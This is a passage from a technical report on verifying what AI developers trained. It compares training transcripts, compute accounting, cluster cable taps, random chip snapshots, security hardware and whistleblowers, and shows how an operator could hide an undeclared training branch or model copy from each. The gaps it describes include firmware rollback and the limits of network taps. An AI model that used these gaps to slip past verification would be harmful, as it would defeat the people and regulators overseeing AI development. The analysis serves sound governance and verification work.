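The operator could even produce a second valid transcript for the branch, identical up to checkpoint 400 and different afterwards. A transcript shows that a valid path leads to the weights the verifier is given, but ruling out a fork requires showing that no other path leaves any checkpoint on that path. Choi and colleagues require "uniqueness", but only in the sense that the developer cannot find a different dataset that honestly leads to the same weights. They deliberately let developers run several experiments with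 different seeds.

SciCheck leaves even more room for undeclared work. Developers can experiment without recording anything and register only the runs they want verified. The published version also does not check that each segment starts where the previous one ended, so someone could record segments from one run and submit the model from another. Nguyen and colleagues propose comparing the hash at the end of each segment with the one at the start of the next. That would tie the submitted model to one line of checkpoints, much as the checkpoint ledger does, but would not reveal a second line that nobody submitted.

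A limit on total computation has the same gap. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose carrying a running count of operations from one proof to the next, so that a run could not exceed its declared maximum. After a fork, the undeclared branch would never submit its count.

Transcripts are more useful when the verifier can compare them with independent evidence of the jobs that ran. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues place taps on the cables between servers inside the cluster. A branch on 500 accelerators would have to exchange data over those cables, and no declared training step would account for the messages. The taps could miss the query copy if it stored one byte per weight and so fitted on a single server, because they do not cover the links inside a server.

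### Snapshots from randomly chosen chips

Shavit proposed collecting such evidence from the chips. At random moments, each chip would pause, save a copy of the weights in its memory and record a hash of them. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips, and the operator would have to supply a valid transcript for every hash they found.

Shavit's example rate is one snapshot per chip every ten days on average. A chip that spent ten days on the branch would have a 63 percent chance of recording at least one. Since 5 percent of the cluster's chips took part, a randomly chosen chip would have about a 3.2 percent chance of holding evidence. Inspecting 72 of the 10,000 chips would then give a 90 percent chance of finding the branch, a far better chance than compute accounting could offer.

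The query copy is harder to find. Inspectors would have to check roughly 2,000 chips to have the same probability of finding one of its 11 accelerators. Even then, the snapshot might not look suspicious, because it would contain the weights of an official checkpoint for which the operator has a valid transcript. The inspectors would have to notice that the chip was supposed to be doing something else at that moment. Shavit's paper acknowledges that people could copy a finished model and use it without detection.

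No chip has this logging, and it would need trustworthy firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip. Shavit points out that an operator might roll back the firmware to an older version without the logging. To work with enclaves, the chip would also have to encrypt each snapshot before saving it to the operator's storage.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes enclosing a separate security processor with each accelerator. A set of these devices could certify that none of them had ever trained a model above a certain size. Unlike a transcript, this certification would cover everything the chips had done. The design remains a proposal, and the verifier would again have to trust hardware in the operator's building.

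### Employees who know about the fork

Evidence from employees needs no new equipment. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes the most readily available of their methods, and note that large AI projects involve hundreds of people. Researchers, managers and the staff who assign machines could all notice undeclared work. A verifier could also interview employees privately and have them check the declarations about their own jobs.

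This works less well when a violation needs few accomplices. A training branch on 500 accelerators would probably involve researchers to prepare the data and engineers to keep it running. A query copy might need only one or two people who control the storage and the assignment of servers, plus whoever uses the answers. Other staff might still have some of the evidence without realising it. For instance, a technician who checked the operator's list of broken servers might find a server that had never needed repair.
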